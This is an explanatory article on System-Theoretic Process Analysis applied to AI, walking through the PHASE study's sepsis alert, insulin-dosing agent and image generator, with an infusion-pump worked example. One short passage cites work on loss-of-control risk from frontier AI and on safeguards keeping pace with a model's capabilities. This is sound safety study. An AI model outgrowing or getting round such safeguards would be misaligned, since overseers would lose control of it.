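# Applying System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to AI systems: how the type of machine learning and the human's role change the hazard analysis

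## How STPA finds hazards, and the study that applied it to three kinds of AI

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for working out how a system could cause an unacceptable loss, ideally before the system is built. It comes from safety engineering, and analysts have applied it to aircraft, cars, nuclear power plants and radiation therapy machines. STPA treats an accident as a failure to control the whole system, including its people and organisations. A broken part can cause that failure, but many accidents happen without any part breaking.

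More recently, researchers have applied STPA to artificial intelligence. Developers train a machine learning model on data instead of writing out its rules, so they may be unable to see why it gives a certain output or to list everything it can produce. This difficulty is mild for a simple statistical model and severe for an image generator. People also play different roles in these systems. A doctor may read an alert and then decide what to do, a device may dose a patient without human intervention, and an artist may use an image generator as a tool. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) applied STPA to one system of each kind to see whether these differences change the analyst's work. They presented their adaptation of the method as a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems) and have since revised the paper substantially.

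### Accidents without a broken part

Older methods of hazard analysis look for failures. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list a system's components, ask how each could fail, and trace the effects upward. In fault tree analysis, they start with the accident and work back through the combinations of failures that could cause it. Both methods date from the middle of the last century, and in the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) grant that such methods suited the electromechanical machines engineers used to build. Engineers who use them assume that a part behaves the same way alone as it does in the whole, so they can combine the results for each part into a result for the system. They also assign probabilities to failures, which makes sense for a valve that wears out at random, but Leveson and Thomas argue that software and people do not fail in this random way.

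Their best-known example is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. On the accepted account, the lander's legs unfolded during the descent and shook the footpad sensors, which sent a brief signal. The onboard computer registered a touchdown and shut off the descent engines about 40 metres above the surface. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) gives the impact speed as 80 kilometres per hour. The sensors had worked within their specification, the software had met its requirements, and the engines had stopped on command, so an engineer who checked each part for failures would have found none. Nobody had written into the software requirements that unfolding legs produce a false signal.

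A more ordinary case involved the car ferries of Washington State. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. The ferries' motion triggered the devices, and the ferry system stopped running until enough tow trucks arrived.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, drew the general lesson in the early 2000s in an accident model called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). STAMP treats safety as an emergent property, meaning that it arises from how the parts interact and can't be found by inspecting any one part. Keeping a system safe then means holding its behaviour within limits, which Leveson calls constraints. For example, if every airline chose its own routes and hours, too many aircraft would try to land at Heathrow at five in the afternoon. Air traffic control has authority over all of them and keeps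 them apart, even when that delays an individual airline. Control in this sense includes maintenance procedures, regulators and the threat of a lawsuit, as well as machinery such as interlocks.

STAMP is a theory of why accidents happen, and STPA is a procedure that applies the theory to a design to find possible accidents before they happen. The theory includes component failures as one kind of cause, so an STPA should in principle find whatever a fault tree finds. Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison to date, STPA found all the scenarios that older methods found, plus many more, at lower cost. But they developed the method, and for support they point readers to presentations at MIT's workshops on STPA, so the claim needs independent confirmation.

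### From a loss to a safety requirement in four steps

The steps are easier to follow on a small system with no AI in it, such as a nurse using an infusion pump. The pump pushes a liquid drug into a patient's vein at the rate the nurse sets. In this example, the physician has ordered 5 milligrams per hour. The hospital pharmacy normally supplies bags with 1 milligram in each millilitre, so the nurse sets 5 millilitres per hour.

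Step one is to define the purpose of the analysis. It starts with losses. A loss, in Leveson and Thomas's definition, "involves something of value to stakeholders". That can be a life, a mission, a reputation or a set of private records, provided that the stakeholders find its loss unacceptable. The stakeholders choose the losses, and the wording should not name components or causes. For the pump one loss will do:

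- L-1: The patient dies or suffers injury from too much or too little of the drug.

The analyst then draws the system boundary. Leveson and Thomas advise including the parts that the designers have some control over, and this leads to the distinction between hazards and losses. The operators of a nuclear plant can control a release of radioactive material, but they cannot control the wind or move the nearest town, which both affect whether the release kills anyone. A hazard is therefore "a system state or set of conditions" that will lead to a loss in a worst-case environment.

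Leveson and Thomas set three criteria for a well-formed hazard. It must be a state or condition of the system, not of a single component or the environment. It must lead to a loss in some worst-case environment. And it must be something people want to prevent. "Brake failure" fails the first criterion because it names a cause instead of a system state. "Aircraft in flight" fails the third because airlines need their aircraft to fly, even though a flight can end in a crash. The description of a hazard should also avoid the word "unsafe", since it is meant to specify what unsafe means.

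In the hospital the boundary can take in the physician, the pharmacy, the nurse and the pump. How sensitive this particular patient is to the drug lies outside it. The hazard is:

- H-1: The patient receives the drug at a rate outside the prescribed range [L-1].

The bracket shows which loss the hazard can lead to. Stating the opposite of the hazard gives a system-level constraint, that the patient must receive the drug at a rate within the prescribed range. A further constraint is that if the rate leaves this range, someone must notice and correct it before it injures the patient.

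In step two the analyst draws the control structure, a diagram of the system as a set of feedback loops. Each loop has a controller, which issues control actions, and a controlled process, which receives them and returns feedback. The controller selects its actions using a control algorithm, which is program logic in software and procedure, training and judgement in a person. The algorithm uses a process model, which consists of the controller's "beliefs" about the process, a term Leveson and Thomas apply to both people and machines. In a person the process model is a mental model, and in a simple device it may be one stored number.

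Components with more authority are placed higher in the diagram. Control actions point down, feedback points up, and sideways arrows carry information that does not constrain the recipient. On the ward, the physician tells the nurse what dose to give, the nurse sets the rate on the pump, and the pump delivers the drug to the patient. For feedback, the nurse reads the pump's displayed rate in millilitres per hour and the patient's blood pressure, and reports to the physician.

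A downward arrow represents control, though the command may not be obeyed. Leveson and Thomas identify control by purposeful decisions towards a goal, usually combined with supervision and authority. Provoking a response is not enough, since a pilot who declares an emergency makes air traffic controllers react but has no authority over them. This test is easy to apply to a valve but harder with software that advises a doctor, as the sepsis case shows.

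Thomas adds that, under control theory, any controller needs a goal, a way to act on the process, a way to observe it, and a model of it. The nurse can't fully observe the process because the display shows a volume per hour, but what matters to the patient is the weight of drug in that volume.

Step three is to identify unsafe control actions (UCAs). A UCA is a control action, or a failure to act, that will lead to a hazard "in a particular context and worst-case environment". The analyst considers four possibilities for each downward arrow.

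| How a control action becomes unsafe | On the ward |
|---|---|
| The controller does not provide it | The nurse does not lower the rate when the physician has halved the dose [H-1] |
| The controller provides it | The nurse sets 5 millilitres per hour when the bag holds 2 milligrams per millilitre [H-1] |
| The controller provides it too early, too late or in the wrong order | The nurse lowers the rate an hour late when the physician has ordered an immediate reduction [H-1] |
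| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The pump goes on delivering the drug when the prescribed course has ended [H-1] |

The last possibility applies only to actions that have a duration. Setting a rate is instantaneous, so that row covers the pump's delivery instead. Leveson and Thomas hold that the four categories are provably complete, though some have subdivisions. For example, an action with an amount, like a dose or a braking force, can be unsafe by being too large, too small or in the wrong direction.

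A full UCA statement has five parts: the source, the type, the control action, the context and the link to a hazard. In the second row of the table, the nurse (source) provides (type) a rate setting of 5 millilitres per hour (control action) when the bag holds 2 milligrams per millilitre (context), which leads to H-1 (link). The patient then receives 10 milligrams per hour, twice the ordered rate. The context makes this setting unsafe, because the same setting is correct with the usual bag. The context has to describe the actual conditions. "When the nurse wrongly thinks the bag is the usual one" doesn't belong there because it gives a reason for the action, and reasons are covered in step four.

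Analysts keep a UCA on the list even when a safeguard already exists. A colleague may double-check every bag, but STPA is a worst-case method, so it assumes the colleague could be too busy to check. The analyst then rewrites each UCA as a constraint on one controller. For example, the nurse must not set 5 millilitres per hour when the bag holds 2 milligrams per millilitre. On its own, this constraint only tells the nurse to be careful, so it isn't useful until the analyst knows why a careful nurse would break it.

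In step four, the analyst identifies loss scenarios. Leveson and Thomas define a loss scenario as a description of the causes that could lead to an unsafe control action or a hazard. There are two classes of loss scenario.

In one class of scenarios, a controller issues an unsafe action. The controller may have failed physically, its control algorithm may be flawed, another controller may have sent it an unsafe command, or its process model may be wrong. If the process model is wrong, the analyst checks whether the feedback was false, late, misread or never part of the design. Suppose that during a shortage the pharmacy sends double-strength bags whose labels look much like the usual ones. The nurse mistakes the bag for a standard one and sets the usual rate of 5 millilitres per hour. The pump displays that rate correctly, and nothing on the display indicates the mistake. No part of the pump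 has failed, so an FMEA of its components would not have caught the overdose.

In the other class, the controller issues a safe action but the system does not carry it out. For example, the nurse notices the stronger bag and correctly sets 2.5 millilitres per hour, but a clamp on the line is closed and no drug reaches the patient. Or the pump returns to its earlier rate after someone changes the battery. This class includes ordinary hardware faults, but Leveson and Thomas warn against merely listing them. An analyst who writes "sensor failure" and "loss of power" without describing the scenario in which they occur is considering one fault at a time, as in FMEA, and will miss combinations.

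From the scenario with the double-strength bag the analyst can derive safety requirements:

- The pump must not start until the nurse has entered the concentration printed on the bag, and it must display the dose in milligrams per hour.
- The pharmacy must tell the ward before it sends a bag of a different strength.

The analyst can trace each requirement back through the scenario to the UCA, H-1 and L-1, so anyone who later wants to drop one can see which loss it is meant to prevent. The pharmacy's requirement applies to an organisation and involves no machine. The pump's requirement adds a new control action, typing in a concentration, which a nurse can also get wrong, so even in this simple example the analyst has to return to step three. Leveson and Thomas describe the method as iterative.

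### The design of the PHASE study

People adapt this procedure to their own fields. Berger's *STPA Guide*, written for the Finnish research institute VTT, teaches it with an autonomous work machine as the running example and marks where her version differs from the official handbook. A technical report from MIT uses STPA to examine health information technology at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, including systems that support clinical decisions. PHASE adapts STPA for systems that contain machine learning.

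Rismani and colleagues kept the four steps and most of the definitions, but they define loss scenarios more narrowly, as the circumstances that could lead to a UCA. This leaves out scenarios in which a safe action is not carried out. The omission matters less in the insulin case because the analysts drew the pump as a separate controller, so a blocked pump shows up as a controller that fails to deliver. If a system's diagram leaves out the actuators, an analyst who followed PHASE exactly could miss such faults.

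Rismani and colleagues investigated how the steps of STPA translate to AI systems and what analysts gain from using the method to find and reduce harms. They chose three real systems that differ in how developers train the model and in what people do while it runs. Convenience also played a part in the choice, because the researchers needed to work closely with the teams building the systems.

The sepsis case concerns a linear regression model, developed at a hospital in the Netherlands, that estimates the likelihood of late-onset sepsis in preterm infants before clinicians suspect it. A clinician makes every decision. At the time of the analysis, the model ran only in shadow mode, meaning clinicians were not using its output for diagnosis.

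The insulin case involves a reinforcement learning agent, a program that learns from rewards which actions to take. Researchers in Canada are developing it to set insulin doses in an artificial pancreas. It is meant to tailor each dose to the patient without human intervention, and it too was still at the research stage.

The text-to-image case covers public demonstration platforms that turn a written prompt into a picture, rather than any single product. The imagined user is a filmmaker who generates images for a storyboard to show a client.

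Rismani and colleagues divided each case into three system boundaries and drew a control diagram for each boundary, nine in all. The three boundaries happened to cover the points of control that they could get information about, and they do not claim that three is the right number.

| Case | The three system boundaries | Where the information came from |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alert | Collecting and processing data; developing and evaluating the model; clinical use | A meeting with the machine learning developer and data scientist; a published paper on the model |
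| Insulin dosing | The agent inside an artificial pancreas; designing the agent; patient care | Regular meetings with two reinforcement learning researchers, one of whom worked on insulin dosing |
| Text-to-image tool | Processing training data; integrating the model with its filters; making a storyboard | Eight interviews and a workshop with 15 participants, among them developers and artists |

The evidence behind the cases is uneven. The text-to-image analysis draws on an interview study, while the sepsis analysis rests mainly on one publication. In the sepsis analysis, the boundary for clinical use describes simulated use because no clinician had yet worked with the alert.

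The lead author carried out the STPA steps alone. She then checked the hazards against the literature and with subject-matter experts, and her co-authors reviewed each analysis. For the text-to-image case, she spent 10 to 12 hours on each boundary, or 30 to 36 hours in total, excluding interviews. Leveson and Thomas describe an industrial project in which a team of eight needed about 300 person-hours to analyze a new automated manufacturing process. The hours are not directly comparable, because the systems differ greatly in size and the lead author already knew the method. Still, an analysis on this scale shows that the method can be applied, but it is unlikely to have found everything.

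The three cases cannot test PHASE, because the guideline was developed from them. According to the supplement, Rismani and colleagues began with the text-to-image case, as part of a comparison between FMEA and STPA, and used the original method without altering it to look for social or ethical risks. They then did the two medical cases, developed the first version of PHASE from all three, and revised it after trying it on students in a graduate course and at workshops. A test would need new systems and analysts who did not help write the guideline. The cases also differ in both the type of model and the human's role, so it is hard to say which of the two produced a given difference in the analysis.

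The main text and the supplement do not always agree. For the sepsis case, Rismani and colleagues report one preliminary meeting in the main text and "conversations with two experts" in the supplement, which may well be the same contact. They list four losses in one place and five in the other, the fifth being loss of quality. For the insulin case, the main text describes monthly meetings over eight months, while the supplement describes bi-weekly meetings from February to August 2023. That is eight meetings versus about fifteen, if "bi-weekly" means every two weeks. The supplement also lists three analysts on that case, but according to the main text the lead author carried out the STPA steps alone. For the text-to-image case, the supplement attributes feedback to "three of the co-authors", but the paper has only two authors besides the lead.

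Some of this looks like text left over from earlier drafts; the supplement still contains a note about a possible addition. None of the discrepancies changes a hazard that the study found, but they leave unclear how much time experts spent on the insulin analysis, the only one of the three in which software acts without a person. The main text and supplement also number the insulin boundaries differently. In the main text, the second boundary is the device in operation, with the agent adjusting the dose, but in the supplement it is the design of the agent. A reader who looks up an unsafe action of the pump under that number in the supplement will instead find the developer's choice of reward function.

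## What differs between supervised, reinforcement learning and generative models

Thomas (2018) lists three things that a controller's process model contains: the current state of the system, the ways the process can change state, and the relationships that must hold among its variables. The nurse with the infusion pump knows the current rate, knows that raising it raises the dose, and knows that the dose is the rate times the concentration. In conventional software, an engineer wrote both the process model and the control algorithm and can locate them. In a trained model they are harder to find, and where to look depends partly on how developers trained it.

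### Three kinds of controller

In supervised learning, developers give a training program many examples with the right answer attached. This answer is the label. For the sepsis alert, an example is a set of measurements from one infant, and the label records whether that infant had sepsis. The program then searches for settings that bring the model's answers close to the labels. The simplest such model is a weighted sum:

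score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each x is a feature, a measured quantity such as heart rate. Each w is a weight, a number set during training that determines how much the feature raises or lowers the score. The constant b is the starting value, and n is the number of features. This is linear regression, the method Rismani and colleagues name for the sepsis model. A weighted sum can fall below 0 or rise above 1, so developers who want a probability usually apply another function that maps the sum into that range.

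The alert needs a rule to turn its score into an action, such as "raise the alarm when the score exceeds 0.8", and this rule completes its control algorithm. The score itself works more like a process model, because it estimates the infant's current state. This process model is limited, since the formula has no term for how the infant's condition will develop or how it would respond to antibiotics. The estimate changes with every new measurement, but the weights change only when developers retrain the model. An analyst can read every weight and work out by hand why a particular infant set off the alarm.

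In reinforcement learning the developers supply no right answers. An agent tries actions in an environment, often a simulated one, and receives a number called the reward after each. Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026), in *RL-STPA*, adapt STPA to such agents and give the standard objective, which written out is:

π* = the policy π that maximises E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … ]

A policy, π, is a rule that maps each state of the environment to an action, and π* is the best policy. The reward is r₀ at step 0, r₁ at step 1, and so on. E is the expected value, the average over all possible outcomes weighted by their probability. The discount factor γ (gamma) is normally a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

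The discount factor, γ, affects safety. Suppose an agent sets a dose every five minutes, and too large a dose causes dangerously low blood sugar two hours, or 24 steps, later. The penalty for that event keeps 79 per cent of its weight in the sum if γ is 0.99 but only 8 per cent if γ is 0.9, so training with the lower value does little to discourage the overdose.

In reinforcement learning, the control algorithm is the policy. Rismani and colleagues instead treat the agent's reward model as the control algorithm and its map of the environment as the process model. The reward fits better as the controller's goal, because it shapes the policy during training but a finished policy can choose actions without it. An analyst who treats the reward as the control algorithm may check that the reward is sensible but not whether the policy learned something else.

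Some reinforcement learning agents learn a process model, meaning a model of how their actions change the environment, but many map observations directly to actions. For these agents, the only explicit process model is the list of observations that developers supply. Insulin acts slowly, so an insulin-dosing agent that receives only the latest glucose reading has no information about whether an earlier dose is still working. Its designers need to include recent doses as well. The policy changes as long as the agent keeps learning. An analyst can inspect the reward function, the simulator and the list of observations. If the policy is a neural network, the analyst can also inspect its many parameters, but nothing indicates what they represent.

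Generative models produce new content, such as text or pictures. Most language models are transformers, a type of neural network that relates each part of its input to the other parts. Developers first train them to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a very large body of text. Training adjusts the model's parameters, its internal numbers, to maximise:

log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

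Here x₁ to xₙ are the n tokens of a training text, in order. Each p is the probability that the model assigns to the actual next token, given the tokens before it. The logarithm, log, turns a product of probabilities into a sum. To generate text, the software picks a next token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

Some image generators, such as Parti, work the same way on tokens that encode pieces of a picture. Rismani and colleagues used Parti's published data card to reconstruct how developers process training data. Other generators use diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it in steps. The text-to-image case covers both designs, so the formula describes only part of it.

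For a language model, the control algorithm consists of the prediction and the rule for picking a token. The explicit part of the process model is the context, which includes the prompt and the model's output so far. Whatever else serves as knowledge of the world is spread across the parameters, where nobody can directly look up a current state. The parameters change when the developer trains or replaces the model, which a company can do without changing its website. The context changes with every sentence, so behaviour can shift within one conversation. An analyst can inspect the prompts, the filters around the model, any documentation of the training data, and samples of the output.

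A generative model is also not always a controller. Its output is a control action if another program executes it as an instruction, but not if it is just a picture in a storyboard.

### Five properties and the steps they burden

Rismani and colleagues argue that AI paradigms put different demands on the analyst because they differ in a handful of properties. Two of the terms have a history in interface design. Yang, Steinfeld and colleagues (2020), in *Re-examining Whether, Why, and How Human-AI Interaction Is Uniquely Difficult to Design*, traced the difficulty of designing for AI to uncertainty about its capabilities and to the complexity of its outputs. They sorted AI systems into four levels and found that designers meet a different subset of the problems at each. For a hazard analysis, five properties matter:

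- Opacity is how hard it is to see why a model produced a given output.
- Capability uncertainty is how hard it is to know what the model can do, and how well.
- Output complexity is how hard it is to list what the model can produce.
- Autonomy is how far the system acts without a person's approval.
- Adaptivity is how much the system's behaviour changes once it is in use, because it goes on learning or because someone updates it.

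Large generative models can have all five properties at once, which makes the properties easy to confuse, but simpler systems can have one without another. A card-shuffling machine can put a deck in about 8 × 10⁶⁷ different orders, yet how it works is easy to understand. A thermostat acts without approval, and it is easy to explain why it turned the heating on. A spam filter that refits a short weighted sum every night is adaptive and still readable. A neural network that answers only "sepsis" or "no sepsis" may be opaque even though it has just two possible outputs. Capability uncertainty and output complexity are the most similar pair, but an analyst can know that a language model can output any string of characters without knowing whether it can write a working computer virus.

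Opacity causes the most trouble in step four, where the analyst has to explain why a controller would act unsafely. In an STPA of a natural-language processing system, Crombie (2025) postulated the same three causes for each of 13 control structures, making 39 scenarios: an inadequate control algorithm, unsafe input from another controller, and a failure of the controller. Flawed process models accounted for 19 scenarios and inadequate feedback for 25, and these uneven numbers suggest that someone had looked at the particular loops. (The three figures add up to more than the 69 scenarios Crombie counts, so some may fall under two headings.) An engineer cannot tell what to fix from "the control algorithm is inadequate" alone, because that is true of any model that makes a mistake.

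Output complexity is a problem in step three. The nurse's rate setting is a single number, and the analyst can ask when each value would be unsafe. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can give about 10⁴⁷⁰ different answers of 100 tokens, so each unsafe control action has to stand for a whole class of answers. Capability uncertainty causes problems earlier, in step one, because stakeholders can't easily name the possible losses from a system whose uses they don't know. Autonomy changes the diagram in step two by removing a person who could have stopped an action. Adaptivity makes the whole analysis go out of date as the system changes.

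Rismani and colleagues do not rate their three systems on each property. For a typical system of each kind, the definitions suggest roughly these ratings:

| Property | Step it burdens most | Linear supervised model | Reinforcement-learned policy | Generative transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opacity | Four: explaining an unsafe action | Low; the weights are readable | High if the policy is a neural network | High |
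| Capability uncertainty | One: choosing losses and hazards | Fairly low; one task, but accuracy on new groups may be unknown | Moderate; one task, but many situations that training never reached | High; open-ended tasks |
| Output complexity | Three: listing unsafe actions | Low; one score | Low for a single dose, higher for a sequence of doses | High |
| Autonomy | Two: drawing who controls whom | Low where a clinician decides | High where the agent sets the dose | Low in a drawing tool, high in an agent that runs commands |
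| Adaptivity | All four, which need repeating | Low between retrainings | High if learning continues in use | Moderate; the context shifts and companies replace models |

The entry for step three seems inconsistent with the study's finding that this step needed very little modification. Step three probably needed so little because the analysis of the image generator hardly dealt with individual images. Many of the unsafe actions it identified belong to the teams that set requirements and filter thresholds, or to the people who write prompts, and those actions are few enough to list.

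### Four systems that strain the categories

Rismani and colleagues list a training-data hazard for the sepsis model, even though it should be the easy case because anyone can read its weights. The training set may contain features that exist only because a physician already suspected sepsis. Data scientists call this label leakage, because the inputs contain information about the answer. A doctor who suspects an infection orders blood tests and has the infant measured more often, and the hospital's database records all of it. A model trained on those records can score well by detecting the doctor's suspicion, and it will also do well in a test on past records, which contain the same signs of suspicion. But on the ward, the model is supposed to give warning before anyone suspects sepsis, when those signs are absent. Rismani and colleagues do not report that this happened, but they connect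 the hazard to loss of life.

Readable weights give limited protection here. Anyone would be suspicious of a large weight on "number of blood tests", but a large weight on an ordinary vital sign could hide the same problem if nurses record that sign by hand only when they are worried. An analyst would have to know how the ward produces its records to notice this. Weights can also mislead when two features rise and fall together, because training may divide the weight between them in almost any proportion. In one loss scenario for this part of the sepsis case, the data team never asked physicians which data to collect or how to process them. The remedy is for the two groups to talk, and it would be the same if the model were a deep neural network.

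A neural network that finds pedestrians in camera images learns from labelled examples, as the sepsis model does, so both use supervised learning. The network has millions of parameters and is about as opaque as an image generator, although its output is only a box around a pedestrian or no box. Opacity evidently depends more on a model's size and architecture than on the kind of training. The same holds in reinforcement learning, where a small policy can be a table that an analyst reads line by line.

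The names of the paradigms describe different aspects of a model. "Supervised" and "reinforcement" describe the training signal, "linear" and "transformer" describe the architecture, and "generative" describes the output. Training a generative model by next-token prediction resembles supervised learning, with the text itself supplying the labels. When Rismani and colleagues compare a linear model with a transformer, the two models differ greatly in size as well as in how they are trained.

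The adaptivity row does not fit a policy that developers freeze before use. Rismani and colleagues present the insulin agent as an example of a system that can adapt while it operates. The four control actions they examine for the device in operation are setting the amount, setting the time, delivering the insulin and monitoring glucose, but none of these updates the policy. A frozen policy could still tailor doses to a patient by taking that patient's history as input, while the rule connecting history to dose would stay fixed. An analyst could then test that fixed policy, as Senczyszyn and colleagues do with a trained drone policy. However, the policy could not learn from changes in the patient. The developer decides whether to freeze the policy, so that decision belongs in the control diagram as a control action.

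The last example is a language model that developers train further by reinforcement learning, which is now normal practice for leading models. They first train the model to predict the next token. Then they let it produce whole answers, score each answer by human preference or an automatic check, and adjust the parameters to raise the expected score. Both formulas apply to the same network. In the second stage, the text so far is the state, the next token is the action, and the score is the reward. The analyst can now also examine the scoring rule and the people who chose it. The first formula becomes a poor guide to behaviour, because the model no longer simply continues text in the most probable way. If the developers then connect the model to tools, it also gains autonomy. Rismani and colleagues say that none of their cases involves an agentic system of this sort, so their three columns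 don't cover it. The analyst needs to rate such a system separately on each property and list its training stages instead of giving it a single label.

### Opening the model or working around it

Analysts have responded to the model's opacity in two ways. The first is to show more of its internal structure in the control diagram. DeepSTPA, a 2023 method, began with a survey of 31 papers that had applied STPA to systems with machine learning. In the surveyed papers, the control diagrams left out the development process, in which data shape the model, and showed the model as a single box. DeepSTPA extends the diagram to the machine learning lifecycle and describes the network's functions layer by layer, so that an analyst can look for root causes inside it. Its developers tried it on an automatic emergency braking system.

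In *UniSTPA*, Kou, Lyu and colleagues (2025) apply both extensions to end-to-end driving, in which developers train the whole chain from sensor data to driving commands together. They analyse a function that drives a car on the motorway. Their control diagram covers information gathering, data preparation, training, verification and deployment. Inside the model they draw separate modules for perception, for navigation, and for prediction and planning, and they look for unsafe control actions within and between these modules. Their examples include three from data preparation, three from training and two from information gathering, in which developers design an incomplete set of road scenes and so bias the training data.

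Kou and colleagues argue that an ordinary STPA, confined to the car in operation, would miss most of these. That is true almost by definition, but STPA can also cover development. They rate the standard method as suited to later phases of development, whereas Leveson and Thomas advise in the *STPA Handbook* that the most efficient time to begin is before the detailed design decisions. Rismani and colleagues used the standard steps and included data collection and model development within their system boundaries. The extension to the lifecycle is therefore a useful reminder about where to draw the boundary, but it hardly requires a new method.

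Extending the analysis into the model is more novel, but it depends on the model having parts. Kou and colleagues restrict their study to modular designs, in which engineers keep perception and planning as separate modules with explicit interfaces. The analyst can then ask what happens if perception passes on a wrong position, and an engineer can put a monitor at the interface. Kou and colleagues also describe monolithic designs, which have no such interfaces because a single model turns sensor data into commands. A network always has layers, but engineers do not assign a job to each layer as they do to a planning module.

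The other response, used in PHASE, is to treat the model as a black box and analyse what surrounds it. Developers told Rismani and colleagues that they controlled the data and the design but had little insight into or control over what a model learns internally. PHASE therefore draws the system boundary around development and use. For the image generator, this analysis identified 22 unsafe control actions in data processing, 16 in integrating the model with its filters and 9 in making a storyboard, without detailed information about any particular model.

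*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) counts technical safeguards such as input checks and redundant sensors as controllers, alongside training, human oversight and government regulation. These controllers can also act unsafely, for example when an output check suppresses correct answers.

STPA has always treated some controllers as closed boxes. Leveson and Thomas point out that control structures often include components for which no executable model exists, such as people. For a pilot, the analyst asks what the pilot can see, what the pilot has learned in training, and who can overrule the pilot. The analyst can ask the same questions about a neural network. But a pilot can usually give some account of a decision, and airlines have long experience of the mistakes pilots make. Both may be missing for a new model, so an analyst who doesn't look inside it needs evidence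 of how it behaves, for example from testing the policy from outside, as Senczyszyn and colleagues do.

The two responses overlap in practice. Kou and colleagues trace the hazards they find inside the driving model to data quality, network architecture and optimisation objectives. All three are development choices, which PHASE would assign to a team. Analysing the model's internals is worthwhile when an engineer can act on the findings, for instance by adding a monitor between two modules. Where there is no such place to intervene, as in most large generative models, describing the layers adds work without producing a requirement that anyone could carry out, so it is better to examine the surrounding process.

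Neither response removes uncertainty about what the model can do. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), which applies STPA to frontier AI, derives the constraint that safeguards must at all times match or exceed the deployed model's actual capabilities and autonomy. If they fall short, the system must detect the mismatch and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict what the model may do. A control diagram can show who has that duty, but that person or team also needs a way to measure the model's capabilities and must repeat the measurement whenever the model changes.

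## Who is in control: a human in the loop, out of the loop, or using a tool

The hazards of an AI system also depend on what people do while it runs, which Rismani and colleagues call the interaction mode. The clinician using the sepsis alert is in the loop, the insulin agent's user is out of the loop, and the filmmaker with an image generator is using a tool. With a control diagram, we can define these labels strictly by who issues the last control action before something happens in the world, what feedback the person gets, and whether the person can override the software in time. Writers on AI use the labels more loosely, and "human in the loop" often means only that a person is present.

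| Mode | Who issues the last control action | What the person sees | Whether the person can stop a bad action |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | The person | The model's output, and usually the process itself | Yes, by not acting on the output |
| On the loop | The software | The software's actions as they happen | Only by reacting before the action takes effect |
| Out of the loop | The software | Results afterwards, if anything | No, but the person may be able to switch the system off |
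| Tool user | The person, who also sets the software its task | The output | Yes, by discarding the output |

A person in the loop and a tool user both make the final decision, but only the tool user starts the process. The sepsis alert runs automatically, and the physician who receives its output controls the infant's treatment rather than the alert. The filmmaker types a prompt, so a control arrow runs from the filmmaker down to the model.

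A person on the loop watches while the software acts and can step in. Rismani and colleagues have no case of this kind. Such a person has control only if they can notice a problem, decide and act before the harm occurs. Suppose a driver who supervises an automated car needs two seconds to notice that it is drifting and one more to steer. The driver can prevent the crash if the car would hit the barrier five seconds after it starts to drift, but not if it would hit after two. In the second case, the driver is out of the loop for that action, despite being the official supervisor.

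Levels of automation are a different classification. In 1978 the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed a ten-step scale, from a computer that offers no help to one that acts on its own. On the middle steps the computer suggests an action, carries it out if the person approves, or carries it out unless the person vetoes it within a set time. The scale describes how one person and one computer share a decision, and it leaves out the organisation around them. An alert that suggests a blood test is on the same step whether the hospital lets physicians ignore it or disciplines them if they do. The hospital's rule can reverse an arrow in a control diagram, as the sepsis case shows.

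### The sepsis alert from the data to the bedside

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection, and it is called late-onset when it begins after a newborn's first week. Its signs resemble those of other conditions in preterm infants, and a blood culture often turns positive only when the illness is well advanced, so clinicians tend to start antibiotics on suspicion. Antibiotics have side effects in infants, so treating an infant who does not have sepsis is harmful, as is treating sepsis too late.

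In *Development and clinical impact assessment of a machine-learning model for early prediction*, van den Berg, Medina and colleagues (2023) describe building the model from the records of very preterm infants admitted between 2008 and 2019. Using blood culture results, they matched 292 infants with late-onset sepsis to 1,497 without it. They derived the features from heart rate and oxygen saturation, measured every minute, and left out variables that would reveal an existing suspicion of sepsis. That precaution guards against label leakage, so the developers had recognized the danger before Rismani and colleagues listed it as a hazard.

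Van den Berg and colleagues tried three techniques and report their main result for logistic regression. Rismani and colleagues call the model a linear regression. Both methods start from the same weighted sum, but logistic regression converts the sum into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

A score of 0 gives a probability of 50 per cent, and a score of 2 gives 88 per cent. An analyst can still read the weights, so the wrong name does not affect the hazard analysis.

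The model performed modestly, with an AUC of 0.73 at the moment when clinicians first suspected sepsis. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen infant with sepsis than to a randomly chosen one without, so chance would give 0.5. Van den Berg and colleagues also replayed whole hospital stays, with the model making a prediction every hour. It detected at least 47 per cent of sepsis cases before clinicians suspected them, without exceeding three alarms a day, the limit set to avoid alarm fatigue. In up to 53 per cent of cases, it gave no warning before clinicians suspected sepsis themselves, so a physician could not rely on the absence of an alarm to rule out sepsis.

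Rismani and colleagues use the same losses for all three system boundaries. These losses are an infant's death or injury, lost staff time, loss of a physician's credibility, loss of a patient's privacy, and lower quality of care or technology.

| Boundary | Hazards, shortened | UCAs | One of the loss scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting and processing data | The training data break privacy rules, are unbalanced, mislabelled or too few, or contain traces of a physician's suspicion | 9 | The team does not inspect the data well enough to notice errors |
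| Developing and evaluating the model | The model performs badly or is not interpretable, or the team does not evaluate it properly for performance, interpretability, privacy and fairness | 12 | Developers tune the model for overall accuracy, and it does badly at early detection |
| Clinical use | The physician misunderstands the output, wrongly diagnoses sepsis and prescribes antibiotics, or diagnoses sepsis too late | 12 | No alarm sounds, so the physician assumes that the risk is low |

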